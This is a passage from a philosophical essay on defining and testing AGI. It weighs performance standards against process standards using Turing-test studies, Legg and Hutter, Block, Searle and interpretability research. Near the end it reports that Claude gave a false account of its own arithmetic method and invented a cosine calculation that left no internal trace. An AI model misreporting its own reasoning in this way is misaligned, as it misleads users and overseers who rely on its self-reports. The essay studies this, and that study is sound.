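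The 73 percent is also odd, because a perfect imitation should win half the time. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025), which criticises the design of earlier experiments, argues that a machine should never beat 50 percent. Jones and Bergen answer that some people also seem more human than others, so a machine can sit at the upper end of the range. Which view is right depends on whether the machine has to be indistinguishable from a human or only good at seeming human. An interrogator who reversed her every judgement would have been right about GPT-4.5 73 percent of the time, so in a sense people could tell it from a human but had the labels the wrong way round. GPT-4.5 therefore fails the first standard, though it did better than a draw on the second.

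Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, extended the result to Finnish. They expected ChatGPT 5.2 to do worse in Finnish because it has less training data and a wide gap between its formal and everyday forms. To limit their own influence on the result, they had the model write its own role prompt from the instructions for human players, and added only a rule about the length of its answers. Judges were right in 17 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in 3. With only 36 games, their true accuracy could be well above chance, but there was little evidence of this. Judges who relied on slang and grammar were wrong more often than right, because they took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human.

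Speech has been harder for machines. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), human judges correctly classified about 84 percent of spoken dialogues between a person and a machine.

These experiments show that a purely behavioural test can give a clear result. But the result mostly reflects how closely a machine resembles a person, and is little help in judging whether it can do a job such as giving tax advice.

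### The same role in a different material

Turing noted that Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, a nineteenth-century design for a computer, was entirely mechanical. He concluded that the use of electricity in both brains and modern computers was only a superficial similarity, and advised looking instead for "mathematical analogies of function". In the 1960s, the American philosopher Hilary Putnam developed a related idea into the argument from multiple realizability.

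Putnam argued against the theory that each kind of mental state is a kind of brain state. If pain were a certain physical and chemical state of the human brain, an octopus could feel pain only if its very different nervous system could be in that same state. He thought it much more likely that creatures in quite different physical states can all feel pain.

He proposed that a state is pain because of the role it plays. Injury tends to cause it, it tends to cause efforts to escape, and it interacts with the creature's other states, such as its beliefs and wishes. Any state that plays this role is pain, whatever the creature is made of. If this view, a form of functionalism, is right, minds do not require brain tissue.

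A lock can be made of brass or steel, but not of a material too soft to hold its shape. Intelligence may likewise be possible in some materials and not others, and finding out whether silicon is suitable takes engineering rather than philosophy.

Nor does functionalism lead all the way to the performance standard. Putnam's roles include relations between one inner state and another, so a machine that gave all the right replies without any such states would not have a mind on his view. The stock example is a machine that looks up every reply in an enormous table. Multiple realizability therefore disposes of the demand for the same physical process but leaves room for a demand that the machine have the same inner organisation. (Putnam himself later gave up functionalism, though not because he had come to think brain tissue special.)

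Supporters of the performance standard must also claim that AGI is a matter of abilities, not mental states. A bookkeeper's ability to multiply is her ability to get products right, and a calculator has that ability even if it has no beliefs. This view is natural for arithmetic but more disputable for something like understanding a friend, where the mental state may be part of what people want.

Landgrebe and Smith don't need to deny multiple realizability, since they already accept that something without our DNA or neurons could hold a conversation. Rapaport also notes that they describe AI as modelling the brain's functions, which leaves open that something other than a brain could carry them out. Their premise that emulation is the only way to AGI therefore has to rest on the difficulty of the alternatives, not on what the machine is made of.

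### A measure with no humans in it

The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter wanted to get away from imitation altogether. In *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, they called the Turing test problematic and supported calls for more direct measures. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, treat intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and express it in a single formula:

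Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

The terms are as follows:

- **π** is the agent. The formula treats it purely as a rule that says how likely each next action is, given everything the agent has observed and done so far.
- **μ** is an environment, which takes in the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards. A game against a fixed opponent is one example. The sum runs over all environments that a computer program could generate, provided that the total reward in each never exceeds 1.
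- **V(π, μ)** is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
- **K(μ)** is the length, in binary digits, of the shortest program that generates the environment. Mathematicians call this its Kolmogorov complexity.
- **2^(−K(μ))** is the weight that the environment gets. Each extra digit in the shortest program halves it.
- **Υ(π)** is the agent's overall score, which lies between 0 and 1.

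Suppose there were only three environments, with shortest programs of 3, 5 and 10 digits. Their weights would be 1/8, 1/32 and 1/1,024. An agent that earned rewards of 0.9, 0.2 and 0 in them would score about 0.119. An agent that earned 0.5, 0.9 and 0.9 would score about 0.092. The first agent scores higher, although the second did far better in two of the three environments, because the simplest environment counts for so much.

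No term in the formula refers to humans or to what happens inside the agent. K measures the complexity of the environment, not of the agent, and the formula does not include the time the agent takes to compute its moves. Two agents that always behave alike get the same score, whether they run on neurons or on chips. Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, accordingly describe this approach as deliberately non-anthropocentric. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still uses it, defining progress in AI as a rise in an agent's hypothetical Legg-Hutter score.

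No program can work out K for every environment, so people can use the formula to clarify what they mean by "more intelligent", but not to calculate a machine's actual score.

Its weights also involve a choice. Legg and Hutter appeal to Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler hypotheses, but *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects that appeal. The appeal is questionable because Occam's razor is advice about which explanation to believe, and it is not obvious why doing well in a simple world should count for more than doing well in a complicated one. Simplicity also depends on the programming language. In a language where the digit 0 stood for chess against a certain opponent, that game would have a weight of 1/2, and all other environments together would have at most 1/2. A machine could therefore get a high score while being little use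 in the world people live in, which is the one that matters for Landgrebe and Smith's definition of AGI.

### Definitions with humans as the yardstick

AI companies define AGI by comparing its performance with that of humans, without requiring it to copy the human mind. Fletcher and Khan compare three of these definitions. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Google defines it as AI at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks. Microsoft says AGI often means the point at which AI can match human performance at all tasks.

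None of these definitions specifies how the machine must work, but they require different levels of performance. A machine that exactly equalled people at every task would be an AGI under Google's and Microsoft's definitions, but not under OpenAI's, which requires it to do better than people.

In "Levels of AGI" (2023), Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind make it an explicit principle that a definition should focus on capabilities, not processes. They conclude that an AGI need not think or understand as people do, and need not be conscious. They rate systems separately on performance and generality. A "competent" system does at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "expert" one reaches the 90th percentile, a "virtuoso" one the 99th, and a "superhuman" one outperforms everyone. These are minimum scores, so exceeding human ability does not count against a machine,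 although it would in Turing's game. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) calls the framework a first step and keeps human abilities as a key reference point.

Even Morris and colleagues do not entirely exclude process from their classification. Their chart lists calculator software under "No AI" but the chess program Stockfish under superhuman narrow AI, although each outperforms every human at one kind of task. This does not affect which systems count as AGI, since neither program is general, but it suggests that how a machine works still affects what people are willing to call intelligent.

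OpenAI's wording has the advantage of tying AGI to the future of people's jobs, which many people care about. It also relies on employers as judges, and they have a reason to be careful because they lose money if the work is bad. Fletcher and Khan report that Ben Mann, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, has proposed an "Economic Turing Test". An AI agent passes for a given job if an employer hires it on the strength of its work without knowing that it is an AI. Mann's threshold is half of all jobs, weighted by money. Hiding that the agent is an AI does less harm here than in Turing's game, because an employer is looking for good work rather than signs of humanity.

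But pay is an imperfect guide to ability. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, objects that economic value is not a cognitive property. A firm may replace a worker with a worse machine because it is cheap, and a machine may match people at something they aren't paid to do, such as consoling a friend. Profit is an even worse guide. According to leaked documents that Fletcher and Khan describe, Microsoft and OpenAI tied the declaration of AGI to $100 billion in profits, which a company could in principle earn from a very narrow product.

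### Aircraft and birds

Defenders of the performance standard often point to flight. Rapaport quotes the computer scientist Edward Fredkin: "We still don't understand feathers, but we can fly." Rapaport also compares Landgrebe and Smith to someone who says that a ladder is the only way to the moon and that no ladder is long enough, when one could take a rocket.

The comparison between birds and aircraft is a good argument against the idea that engineers must copy the only working example they have. For most of history, only animals flew under their own power. Engineers needed to understand lift but not feathers, and they succeeded with fixed wings and propellers, which no bird has.

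Flight also shows that a machine can cope with a system that nobody can predict in detail. Landgrebe and Smith call turbulence one of the simplest sorts of complex system, and no pilot has an exact forecast of the gusts ahead. Aircraft get through turbulence because engineers make the wings strong enough for a wide range of gusts and pilots correct for each disturbance as it comes. Landgrebe and Smith might reply that gusts vary within measured limits and that conversation has no such limits.

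The comparison with flight is weaker when it comes to judging success. People who disagreed about how birds fly could still agree on whether the Wright brothers' machine had left the ground and landed under control. Only some parts of intelligence have tests this clear. A proof is valid or invalid whoever wrote it, and a chess program wins or loses. But there is no comparable test for whether someone has comforted a grieving friend well, and no agreed list of the tasks that together amount to intelligence.

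Flying is also only one of the things birds do. An airliner cannot perch on a twig, find its own food or reproduce. If engineers had set out to match birds in general, they would still be failing. Landgrebe and Smith seem to think intelligence is more like being a bird than like flying, which is why they say that its parts work only together. The history of aviation cannot show that they are wrong, but it does show that engineers can match an ability that has a clear test of its own without copying the creature that first had it.

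### Who chooses the tasks

Aguilera Briones objects that, without an agreed list of tasks, whoever claims to have built an AGI usually writes the list. A machine's results show only as much generality as the tasks cover. Someone who claims that a machine does better than humans at cognitive tasks has also chosen, without saying so, which humans and tasks to include and what help or time each side gets.

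Suppose there are 100 tasks that people consider important, and a machine beats the typical adult at 60 of them. Its maker can publish a benchmark of 40 tasks on which it always wins, a sceptic can publish one of 40 on which it always loses, and both results will be accurate. If a third person draws 20 of the 100 tasks at random, the machine will win about 12, and rarely fewer than 8 or more than 16.

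Aguilera Briones also gives the best defence of the performance standard. If a system produces expert work across a wide range of paid occupations, insisting on some further sign of generality can look like a metaphysical objection to an obvious fact. This defence is reasonable when the range really is wide, but it assumes that somebody has checked the range fairly. Fletcher and Khan point out that "Levels of AGI" leaves open which tasks should count and how to sample them.

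The objection is to who examines the results, so it would also apply to a process standard, because somebody would have to decide which inner processes count. Aguilera Briones suggests part of a remedy, which is to accept that a definition captures generality only if it fixes a broad range of domains before anyone sees how a machine performs, or requires the machine to handle conditions nobody prepared it for.

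Turing's game goes further in one respect, because the interrogator chooses the questions and can change course partway through. A test could keep that feature without requiring the machine to pass as human. A hostile examiner would set whatever tasks she liked and score the machine on how well it did them, with no penalty for doing them too well to seem human. Jones and Bergen's interrogators, whose job was to identify the human, mostly made small talk, which would be a poor way to test a machine's abilities.

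A sceptical examiner might be tempted to keep adding tasks until the machine failed, or to demand more than any one person can do. She too would have to fix the range of tasks in advance.

### Whether rewards capture intelligence

Landgrebe and Smith have a different objection to measures like Legg and Hutter's. In their 2021 paper, they argue that such definitions are too weak to capture even what we mean when we call an insect intelligent. They think a program that learns to collect rewards has only solved an optimisation problem. Rapaport quotes their remark that in machine learning "the machine does not learn anything" and merely computes algorithms from the theory of optimisation.

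This is partly a fair point about performance. A reward is a number that somebody has picked, and it may not match what anyone wants, as when Microsoft scored XiaoIce by the length of its conversations. In Legg and Hutter's formula, the agent also receives the reward as a signal and has to pursue it. A chess master who loses on purpose to cheer up a child would get a low score for that game, however well she can play. An insect has needs of its own, but the formula measures how well an agent pursues goals that others have set.

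That is a reason to choose rewards more carefully, and perhaps to doubt that one formula can cover everything, but not to stop judging by results. One could even write Landgrebe and Smith's own insect-level test as a reward, by giving a robot a point for each day it survives and more points for each working copy it makes.

The remark that a machine merely optimises is a claim about process, like Landgrebe and Smith's complaint about how AlphaGo works. Rapaport replies that learning, in animals as well as machines, might turn out to be the "mere" computation of algorithms, and asks why nobody could develop a computable theory of how animals learn. If a robot looked after somebody's frail father as well as a good nurse would, the family would have the help they wanted, whether or not the robot had learnt anything in Landgrebe and Smith's sense.

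## Whether success by non-human means counts as thinking

A third position lies between judging a machine only by its results and insisting that it work as people do. On this view, how a system produces its answers matters, but a good process need not be human.

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the American philosopher Ned Block imagines that we meet Martians, learn their languages, trade with them, write for their journals and enjoy their films. Psychologists from both planets then discover that Martian minds process information quite differently from ours, as if two teams of engineers had made different choices at every step. Block thinks it would be "crude human chauvinism" to conclude that the Martians are not intelligent. But he also thinks that some processes can produce intelligent-looking behaviour without any intelligence, and he describes a machine to show this.

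### Block's table of conversations

Imagine every conversation that people could type in an hour. There are finitely many, because English has a limited number of words and people type at a limited speed. A very large team of programmers picks out the conversations in which one party's side is sensible throughout, perhaps by asking what Block's Aunt Bertha would say, and records them all. The machine then works like this:

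1. The interrogator types a sentence, A.
2. The machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B.
3. The interrogator types C.
4. The machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, picks one and types its fourth sentence.

The machine continues this way until the hour is up. If the programmers have done their job, it has a sensible reply to anything anyone types. Yet Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster". When it makes a clever pun, it is repeating one that a programmer thought of and put there.

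He compares it to a man called Jones who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once. Jones plays Black on one board and White on the other, and copies each grandmaster's moves onto the other's board. Anyone who found this out would stop taking the games as evidence that Jones is clever.

The example shows that outputs alone are not enough to establish whether a system is intelligent. Two systems could reply sensibly in every conversation they had or might have had, yet only one of them might be thinking. Careful judges would face the same problem. ELIZA fooled people who didn't probe it, but no amount of probing within the hour would expose the table machine, because its replies are sensible.

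The example excludes one kind of process without requiring any other, so Block can reject the machine and still accept the Martians. He admits he can't say much about what the machine lacks. He calls it "richness" of information processing and suggests that it may have something to do with general principles of learning and problem solving. (François Chollet's measure of how efficiently a system acquires new skills is one attempt to quantify something similar.) Block thinks he doesn't need to say more, because we could reject a definition of life that included paper clips without having a better one.

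A later reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, argues that Block's machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not its inner process. One possible flaw in that behaviour is that the machine cannot discuss recent news, since programmers who finished last year cannot have included yesterday's election. Block answers that they could make it imitate an intelligent Robinson Crusoe who has heard no news for twenty-five years. Another possible flaw is that the machine's table eventually runs out, but Block notes that no human could pass a test lasting five hundred years either.

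### Why no real machine uses the table

Block needs his machine to be possible only in logic, which is just as well. Take a conversation of 100 words, less than a minute of talk, with each word drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000. The number of possible strings is

10,000¹⁰⁰ = (10⁴)¹⁰⁰ = 10⁴⁰⁰

Most of the 10⁴⁰⁰ possible strings are gibberish, but if only one in 10¹⁰⁰ made sense, 10³⁰⁰ would remain, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. For an hour-long conversation, Block uses an estimate of 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences and 100 sentences per conversation, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings.

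The programmers could save space by arranging the conversations as a tree, with a single reply to each thing the interrogator might say. If the interrogator supplies half of the 100 words, the tree has to allow for 10,000⁵⁰, or 10²⁰⁰, possibilities, which is vastly fewer than before but still far too many to store.

Bishop (2020) reports in *Artificial Intelligence is stupid and causal reasoning wont fix it* that the computer scientist Judea Pearl rejects the table for this reason. Pearl concludes that a machine able to answer questions about a story needs a compact representation of it and an efficient way to extract answers. The same is true of any real machine that converses well on any topic. GPT-3's 175 billion parameters could not hold a separate reply for each of 10²⁰⁰ conversations, and neither could a model a million times larger. Such models must generate their replies from something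 vastly smaller than a list of them.

This arithmetic rules out a machine that consists only of a table, but not one that uses smaller tables. Bishop notes that chatbots such as XiaoIce have relied partly on stored responses. Block suspected that a modest number of stored conversations, together with tricks like ELIZA's, might do as well as most people, since people get bored, misread questions and ramble. So a short, undemanding chat is weak evidence of a rich process, much weaker than a long and varied interrogation.

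Defenders of the performance standard could add a condition that excludes Block's lookup table. The AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon said that the task of intelligence is to avert an exponential explosion of search, so perhaps intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly without that explosion. Block replies that this concedes his point, because the new condition concerns what happens inside the machine. He seems right about how to define intelligence, but his point matters less to someone who uses performance only as evidence of it. Because storage on Earth is limited, that person can keep judging machines by their answers and never encounter Block's counterexample.

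Block doesn't think avoiding a combinatorial explosion is enough for a machine to count as thinking. He imagines a computer that starts with the position and velocity of every particle in your body and calculates how they move. It could control a robot that behaves exactly as you would, without using a lookup table. Block thinks, though he doesn't claim to prove it, that when the robot seems to be doing philosophy, the computer is only calculating trajectories. If he is right, even a perfect physical simulation of a thinker might not think.

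### Simulated storms and synthetic diamonds

Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, argues that running a program, however complex, is not enough for understanding. He imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing. He knows no Chinese, but he has rules in English that tell him which symbols to hand out in response to others, by shape alone. The people outside call one batch a story and another batch questions about it. Eventually the rules and his skill at following them improve until his answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand any Chinese. A computer running the same rules has nothing he doesn't have, so Searle concludes that it doesn't understand either.

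Bishop, who accepts the conclusion, sets out the argument formally:

1. Syntax is not sufficient for semantics. Rules about the shapes of symbols do not supply what the symbols mean.
2. Programs are formal. They consist only of such rules.
3. Minds have content. Thoughts are about something.
4. Therefore programs are not minds.

The Chinese room is meant to support the first premise. Critics in Berkeley answered that the man is only one part of a system, and that the whole system, including the rule book and scratch paper, understands Chinese. Searle replies that the man could memorise the rules, do all the work in his head and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. This reply assumes that if anything inside a person understood Chinese, the person would too. One possible objection is that our brains do many things we don't know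 how to do ourselves, such as the processing that lets us see depth.

In Bishop's example, the man gets a joke told to him in English and laughs, but if someone passes the same joke into the room in Chinese, he may hand out the right response without finding anything funny.

Searle thinks that brains are machines, and that another machine could think if it had causal powers equal to theirs. But in his view, running the right program is not enough. Even if a program went through the same steps as a Chinese speaker's mind, the man in the Chinese room could follow it without understanding Chinese. His argument also grants that the room's answers are perfect, so it places no limit on what a machine can do.

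In "Minds, Brains, and Programs" (1980), John Searle observes that nobody expects a computer simulation of a five-alarm fire to burn the neighbourhood down, or a simulated rainstorm to drench us. He sees no more reason to expect a simulated mind to think.

The philosopher John Haugeland compared artificial intelligence to artificial diamonds. A simulated diamond, such as cubic zirconia, only looks like a diamond. A synthetic diamond is made in a laboratory, but it is a real diamond because it is carbon with the right crystal structure. Similarly, a machine's intelligence might be simulated, or it might be artificial but real. Jewellers can tell the two stones apart because people agree about what makes something a diamond. There is no such agreement about intelligence, so the comparison clarifies the question but does not settle it.

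Daniel Dennett, another American philosopher, noted that a chemically perfect imitation of Château Latour is still a fake, whereas any vodka is real vodka, whoever made it. Someone who denied intelligence to a machine only because people had built it would be treating intelligence like the wine, as something that depends on its origin. Searle doesn't do this, since he would accept that an artificial machine with the right causal powers could think.

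Rapaport replies that an emulation can sometimes be the real thing, particularly when it emulates information processing, and he considers cognition a kind of information processing. A simulated storm gets nothing wet, but a pocket calculator simulated on a phone produces real sums, and two people who play on a simulated chessboard play a real game of chess. If thinking is like adding in this respect, a good enough emulation of thinking is also thinking.

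Searle would say that Rapaport's reply ignores the difference between calculating and understanding. In Searle's view, an adding machine understands nothing, and its digits stand for numbers only because we read them that way. Both men could be right about the calculator, which may add without understanding addition. Rapaport's reply is therefore very strong for abilities, where only the correct sum matters. It settles the question of understanding only if understanding is itself a kind of information processing, which the two sides dispute.

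### Intelligence as trial and revision

Block describes a process that is too simple to count as intelligence, but doesn't say what kind of process would count. Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026) try to do so in *Process-Constituted Intelligence*. They think that intelligence is the activity of attempting, failing and revising, and that a finished proof or painting is only a trace of that activity.

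One proposed standard for equivalence is looser than Pylyshyn's strong equivalence, which requires the same algorithm, and stricter than matching outputs. Confusingly, the new standard is also called "strong equivalence", and Pylyshyn's is renamed "hard equivalence". Under the new standard, two systems are equivalent to the extent that they share seven features of process, even if they implement those features in entirely different ways. A swarm of honeybees choosing a nest site can qualify, and so can a slime mould, a single cell that builds efficient transport networks by reinforcing productive paths and pruning others.

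They then check nine kinds of AI agent, from the prompting methods of 2022 to the coding agents and "AI scientists" of 2026. A system "displays" a feature if its output looks as though the feature is present when it isn't.

| Feature | What the solver does | The nine kinds of agent |
|---|---|---|
| Trial and revision | Makes many attempts and learns from the failures | All carry it out, though reasoning models do so only on hard tasks |
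| Temporal extension | Comes back to the work and builds on earlier attempts | All only display it |
| Engagement with uncertainty | Tolerates not knowing and notices badly posed problems | All only display it |
| Feedback with the medium | Changes course when the material resists | Seven carry it out, two lack it |
| Value-laden framing | Judges which problems and moves are worth pursuing | One displays it, eight lack it |
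| Accountability in dialogue | Answers to others who challenge its reasoning | Four display it, five lack it |
| Formative dimension | Becomes a different solver through practice | Three display it, six lack it |

So AI agents carry out at most two of the seven. Richardson and colleagues consider framing the most important. An agent can revise its plan when a test fails, but it does not revise its idea of the task, because a person has set the objective. Even the AI scientists rank hypotheses by criteria that somebody fixed beforehand.

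There is evidence that a system can match people's outputs through a different process. Centaur is a language model trained on more than ten million choices that people made in 160 psychology experiments. It predicts behaviour on new tasks better than models designed for those tasks. But it often still matches people's choices when researchers remove the instructions or make them misleading, which suggests that it isn't using the instructions' meaning. In a separate comparison on thirty cognitive tasks, researchers could use measures of process to distinguish people from AI agents even where both did equally well.

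The seven features make a plausible list of what good researchers do, but the verdicts on machines seem harsher than those on animals. An AI agent that keeps notes in a file and reads them back is judged only to display temporal extension, because the solver itself has to carry what it learnt. Yet the biological examples of this feature include trails, and the slime mould remembers where it has been by sensing the slime it left there. If a trail counts as part of the colony, it is hard to see why the file doesn't count as part of the agent. The agent is also said not to frame its own problem, because a person chose the goal, but bees get credit for framing because natural selection defines what makes a good nest, even though no bee chose that goal.

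The criterion is also hard to reconcile with Scheler's definition of intelligence, which rules out trial and error. A machine that solved a new problem at once would do well by Scheler's standard but poorly by this one. People who think the process matters therefore have to choose which process counts as thinking, and they disagree about it.

Richardson and colleagues propose measuring the features with "process audits" that give people and machines the same tasks. An examiner might set a problem with too little information to determine a single answer, dispute the solver's answer halfway through, or set a related problem weeks later with the solver's notes removed. A solver with a worse answer could score higher if it went through a fuller process.

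These would be useful tests, but they still mostly measure behaviour, including what a person says while thinking aloud and the steps a machine records. In principle, Block's programmers could have filled their table with false starts, second thoughts and thoughtful replies to objections, and the machine would do well on most of the audit. Examiners therefore sometimes have to look inside a system to find out what it is doing.

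### How a Claude model adds 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, adds two-digit numbers. The model used neither a memorised table nor the method taught in school, which Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) mentions as the two obvious guesses. The case is useful because a table was a real possibility. There are only 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99.

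Given 36 + 59, the model works along two paths at once:

1. **A rough path.** Some parts of the model respond to the approximate size of the numbers. They combine something near 36 with something near 60 and arrive at a sum near 92.
2. **An exact path.** Other parts respond only to the last digits. They recognise a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9, and look up that the sum ends in 5.
3. **The combination.** The answer is near 92 and ends in 5, so the model gives 95.

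The rough path doesn't need to be precise, because numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so for any estimate between 90 and 100 the closest one is 95. The exact path uses a small memorised table of one-digit sums, as many people do.

Lindsey and colleagues also found that the part that handles "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" is active outside arithmetic exercises. In one text, the model had to predict when volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* came out. The right year is 1995, which is 1959 plus 36. When the researchers replaced that part with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the model's prediction changed to 1998. This is what should happen if the model is using the last digits, since 9 plus 9 is 18, and a table of memorised answers to sums would not explain it.

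Anthropic's researchers then asked Claude how it had got 95. It said it added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. But when they traced the sum again in this conversation, they found the same two paths as before. Anthropic suggests that the model learnt to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people had written, but had to learn to do arithmetic without any such guide.

Lindsey and colleagues study the model through a simplified stand-in, and they say the method gives them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they try. The best evidence for their account comes from the experiments in which they changed the original model and got the predicted effect.

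Here is how the sum fares under the four standards:

- **Same physical process.** The model fails, as any software does.
- **Same algorithm.** It fails if we compare it with the school method. A pupil works out the last digit first and carries the 1, and the model's rough path makes carrying unnecessary. The comparison is less clear with an adult who estimates first and then corrects the last digit, though she probably does one after the other.
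- **Same outputs.** It passes on this sum, because any careful person also gets 95.
- **Equal or better results.** It passes, because 95 is correct.

We can't tell from one right answer whether the model would also make the same mistakes as a person. If the correct answer is 95, a pupil who forgets to carry gets 85. A model whose rough estimate was too low would also give 85, so that error wouldn't distinguish them. But an estimate can also be too high, giving 105, and it can go wrong on a sum such as 31 + 42, which needs no carrying. If there were enough errors, somebody who saw only the answers to several thousand sums might be able to work out which method had produced them.

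Claude's explanation is separate from its calculation, and how good it is depends on what the questioner wanted. It is fine as a lesson in how to add but false as a report on what the model did. This is a difficulty for Turing's comparison with an oral exam, because Claude could pass such an exam on carrying without having carried anything. The exam would show that Claude knows the school method, but not that it used that method.

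Block's objection to the table doesn't apply to the model's addition, because no programmer supplied the answer and the method works for sums in many settings. Searle's objection applies in full, as it does to every program. The seven features don't help much in deciding whether the model thinks when it adds, because a sum as easy as 36 plus 59 involves no trial and revision, either for Claude or for a bookkeeper who adds it at a glance. It seems fair to say that the model calculates, by a real method that few if any people use, and that the case can't show more than that.

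### When a strange method is a reason for doubt

The philosophers Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf argue that it is a bias to dismiss a machine's strategy merely because it differs from the human one. Some people will feel, for example, that the two-path method is a trick and that carrying the 1 is real addition. Millière and Rathkopf leave room to criticise a strategy for other reasons, such as working only on a narrow range of cases.

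This argument applies the lesson of Block's Martians to real machines, and it seems right. The school method is one of several that people have used, and nobody doubts that a person using an abacus is adding. If carrying has any advantage over the two paths, it is that a pupil who carries correctly can add numbers of any length, which would be a reason to prefer it whether or not humans had invented it.

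A non-human method can still be a reason for caution, because we know how human methods tend to fail and may not know how this one does. In 2018 researchers made a 3D-printed turtle with small changes to its surface, and an image classifier labelled it a rifle from every viewpoint they tested. Bishop reports that the classifier recognised an unaltered turtle almost every time. Its scores on ordinary pictures did not reveal that it was relying on details that people ignore. This is an objection to the method's unreliability, and it would be just as strong if people were fooled in the same way.

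When Anthropic's researchers asked Claude for the cosine of a large number, it sometimes made up an answer and reported a calculation that they could find no trace of. Claude also gives a false account of how it adds, but it does use a real method, which works along two paths, so we have a reason to trust its next sum that we don't have for its next cosine.

The psychologist Chaz Firestone uses a distinction from cognitive science between performance, which is what a system does on a given occasion, and competence, which is what it is able to do. A tired bookkeeper who adds a column wrongly hasn't lost the ability to add. Block relies on a similar distinction when he defines the view he is attacking in terms of a capacity to respond sensibly. Under that definition, a paralysed person, or a clever one pretending to be stupid, doesn't count as unintelligent.

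Machines deserve the same allowance as people. A model may fail a hard problem when it has to answer in one word, but succeed when it can write out its working. If we let a person use paper but forbid the machine to do the equivalent, the result may reflect our rules rather than a difference in ability. Still, this allowance shouldn't excuse every failure. Anyone who claims that a model "really" has an ability should be able to name conditions in which the model shows it.

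A system can also perform well without the ability it seems to have. Jones's chess is the clearest example, because his skill is in copying moves, which we could discover by taking away one of the grandmasters. Similarly, an examiner who suspects that a machine lacks an ability can change whatever the suspected shortcut depends on and see whether the machine still performs well. This approach treats people and machines alike, and it doesn't require either to work like the other.

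### Whether a partial emulation can understand

The computer scientist Anders Søgaard has argued that language models can understand language. Landgrebe and Smith report that his case rests on two claims: that where there is semantics, there is understanding, and that machines are capable of at least one kind of semantics. He calls this kind "inferential" semantics. It concerns valid inference and so, on Landgrebe and Smith's reading, how words and sentences relate to one another. He adds that machines with sensors, such as a radio and a camera, could also learn "referential" semantics, which connects words to the world.

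Landgrebe and Smith reply that inferential semantics in a machine is only syntax under another name. They compare Søgaard's use of "semantics" to defining flying as moving in the air, then jumping up and down and shouting "See, I am flying!" In their view, spoken words mean something because the speaker intends them to. Writing preserves only a trace of those intentions, in the patterns of the symbols, and training can capture only these patterns. A reader brings the meaning back by interpreting the text.

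The joke is fair if he has only changed a definition, but research on what happens inside models suggests that there is more to it than that. Landgrebe and Smith write that a model's operations have nothing to do with inference, which they consider exclusively human. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found that it internally represented Texas before answering Austin, though it also used a more direct shortcut. When they replaced the representation of Texas with that of California, the model answered Sacramento, as we would expect from a two-step inference. Anthropic also found that the model uses some of the same internal features for smallness and oppositeness in English, French and Chinese, so those features cannot be tied to the symbols of one language.

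Landgrebe and Smith can follow Searle and reply that this is still syntax, however elaborate, and that it has meaning only for the people who interpret it. The experiments can't refute that, but they do show that Landgrebe and Smith's phrase "patterns that recur in similar texts" is a poor description of what the model has learnt.

The two authors then extend the argument to all future machines. They say that people could eventually emulate the mind if it were a machine, but that a computer can only partly emulate a complex system, as a weather forecast does the weather. On their view, nobody can model will and consciousness mathematically, so a partial emulation will always leave them out and will never understand.

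The comparison with a forecast does not by itself show that a partial emulation lacks understanding. A forecast isn't wet, but a perfect simulation of the weather wouldn't be wet either, so the forecast isn't dry because it is partial. Partial understanding is also familiar in people. Searle says that he understands English well, French less well and German even less, though he insists that a computer's understanding is zero rather than partial. If understanding comes in degrees, and if Rapaport is right that an emulation of cognition can be real cognition, a partial emulation might understand partially.

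To block this argument, Landgrebe and Smith must claim that a will or consciousness is essential, so that a machine without it doesn't think even partially, just as a car without an engine doesn't drive a little. Some philosophers would accept that about understanding. But then how incomplete the emulation is wouldn't matter, because a machine that lacked only a will would be no closer to thinking than one that lacked nearly everything.

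Landgrebe and Smith themselves say that classifying and translating texts require no semantics, though people once took translation as a sign that a machine understood what it read. If a machine can translate a contract without understanding it, then showing that machines never understand anything does not show which other jobs they will be unable to do.

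## Whether Landgrebe and Smith's argument needs exact emulation

Landgrebe and Smith want to show that machines will never be able to do what people do, not only that they will never understand it. For this they rely on the claim that nobody can model a complex system such as the human brain. Rapaport thinks they expect too much of such a model. As he summarizes it, they argue that AGI requires a perfect emulation of the brain and that this is mathematically impossible. He replies that AI researchers neither want nor need a perfect emulation, and that our inability to produce one now doesn't show that nobody ever will.

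### Rapaport's objection and the reply

Rapaport finds the demand for perfection in several passages of the book. Landgrebe and Smith write that "inexact predictions are insufficient" for an AGI meant to replace people at complex tasks in natural environments. They want self-driving cars to have the kind of reliability that a mathematical proof can give. They also say that to explain how the mind depends on the body, we would have to understand every cell that contributes to consciousness, in individual people rather than in people in general.

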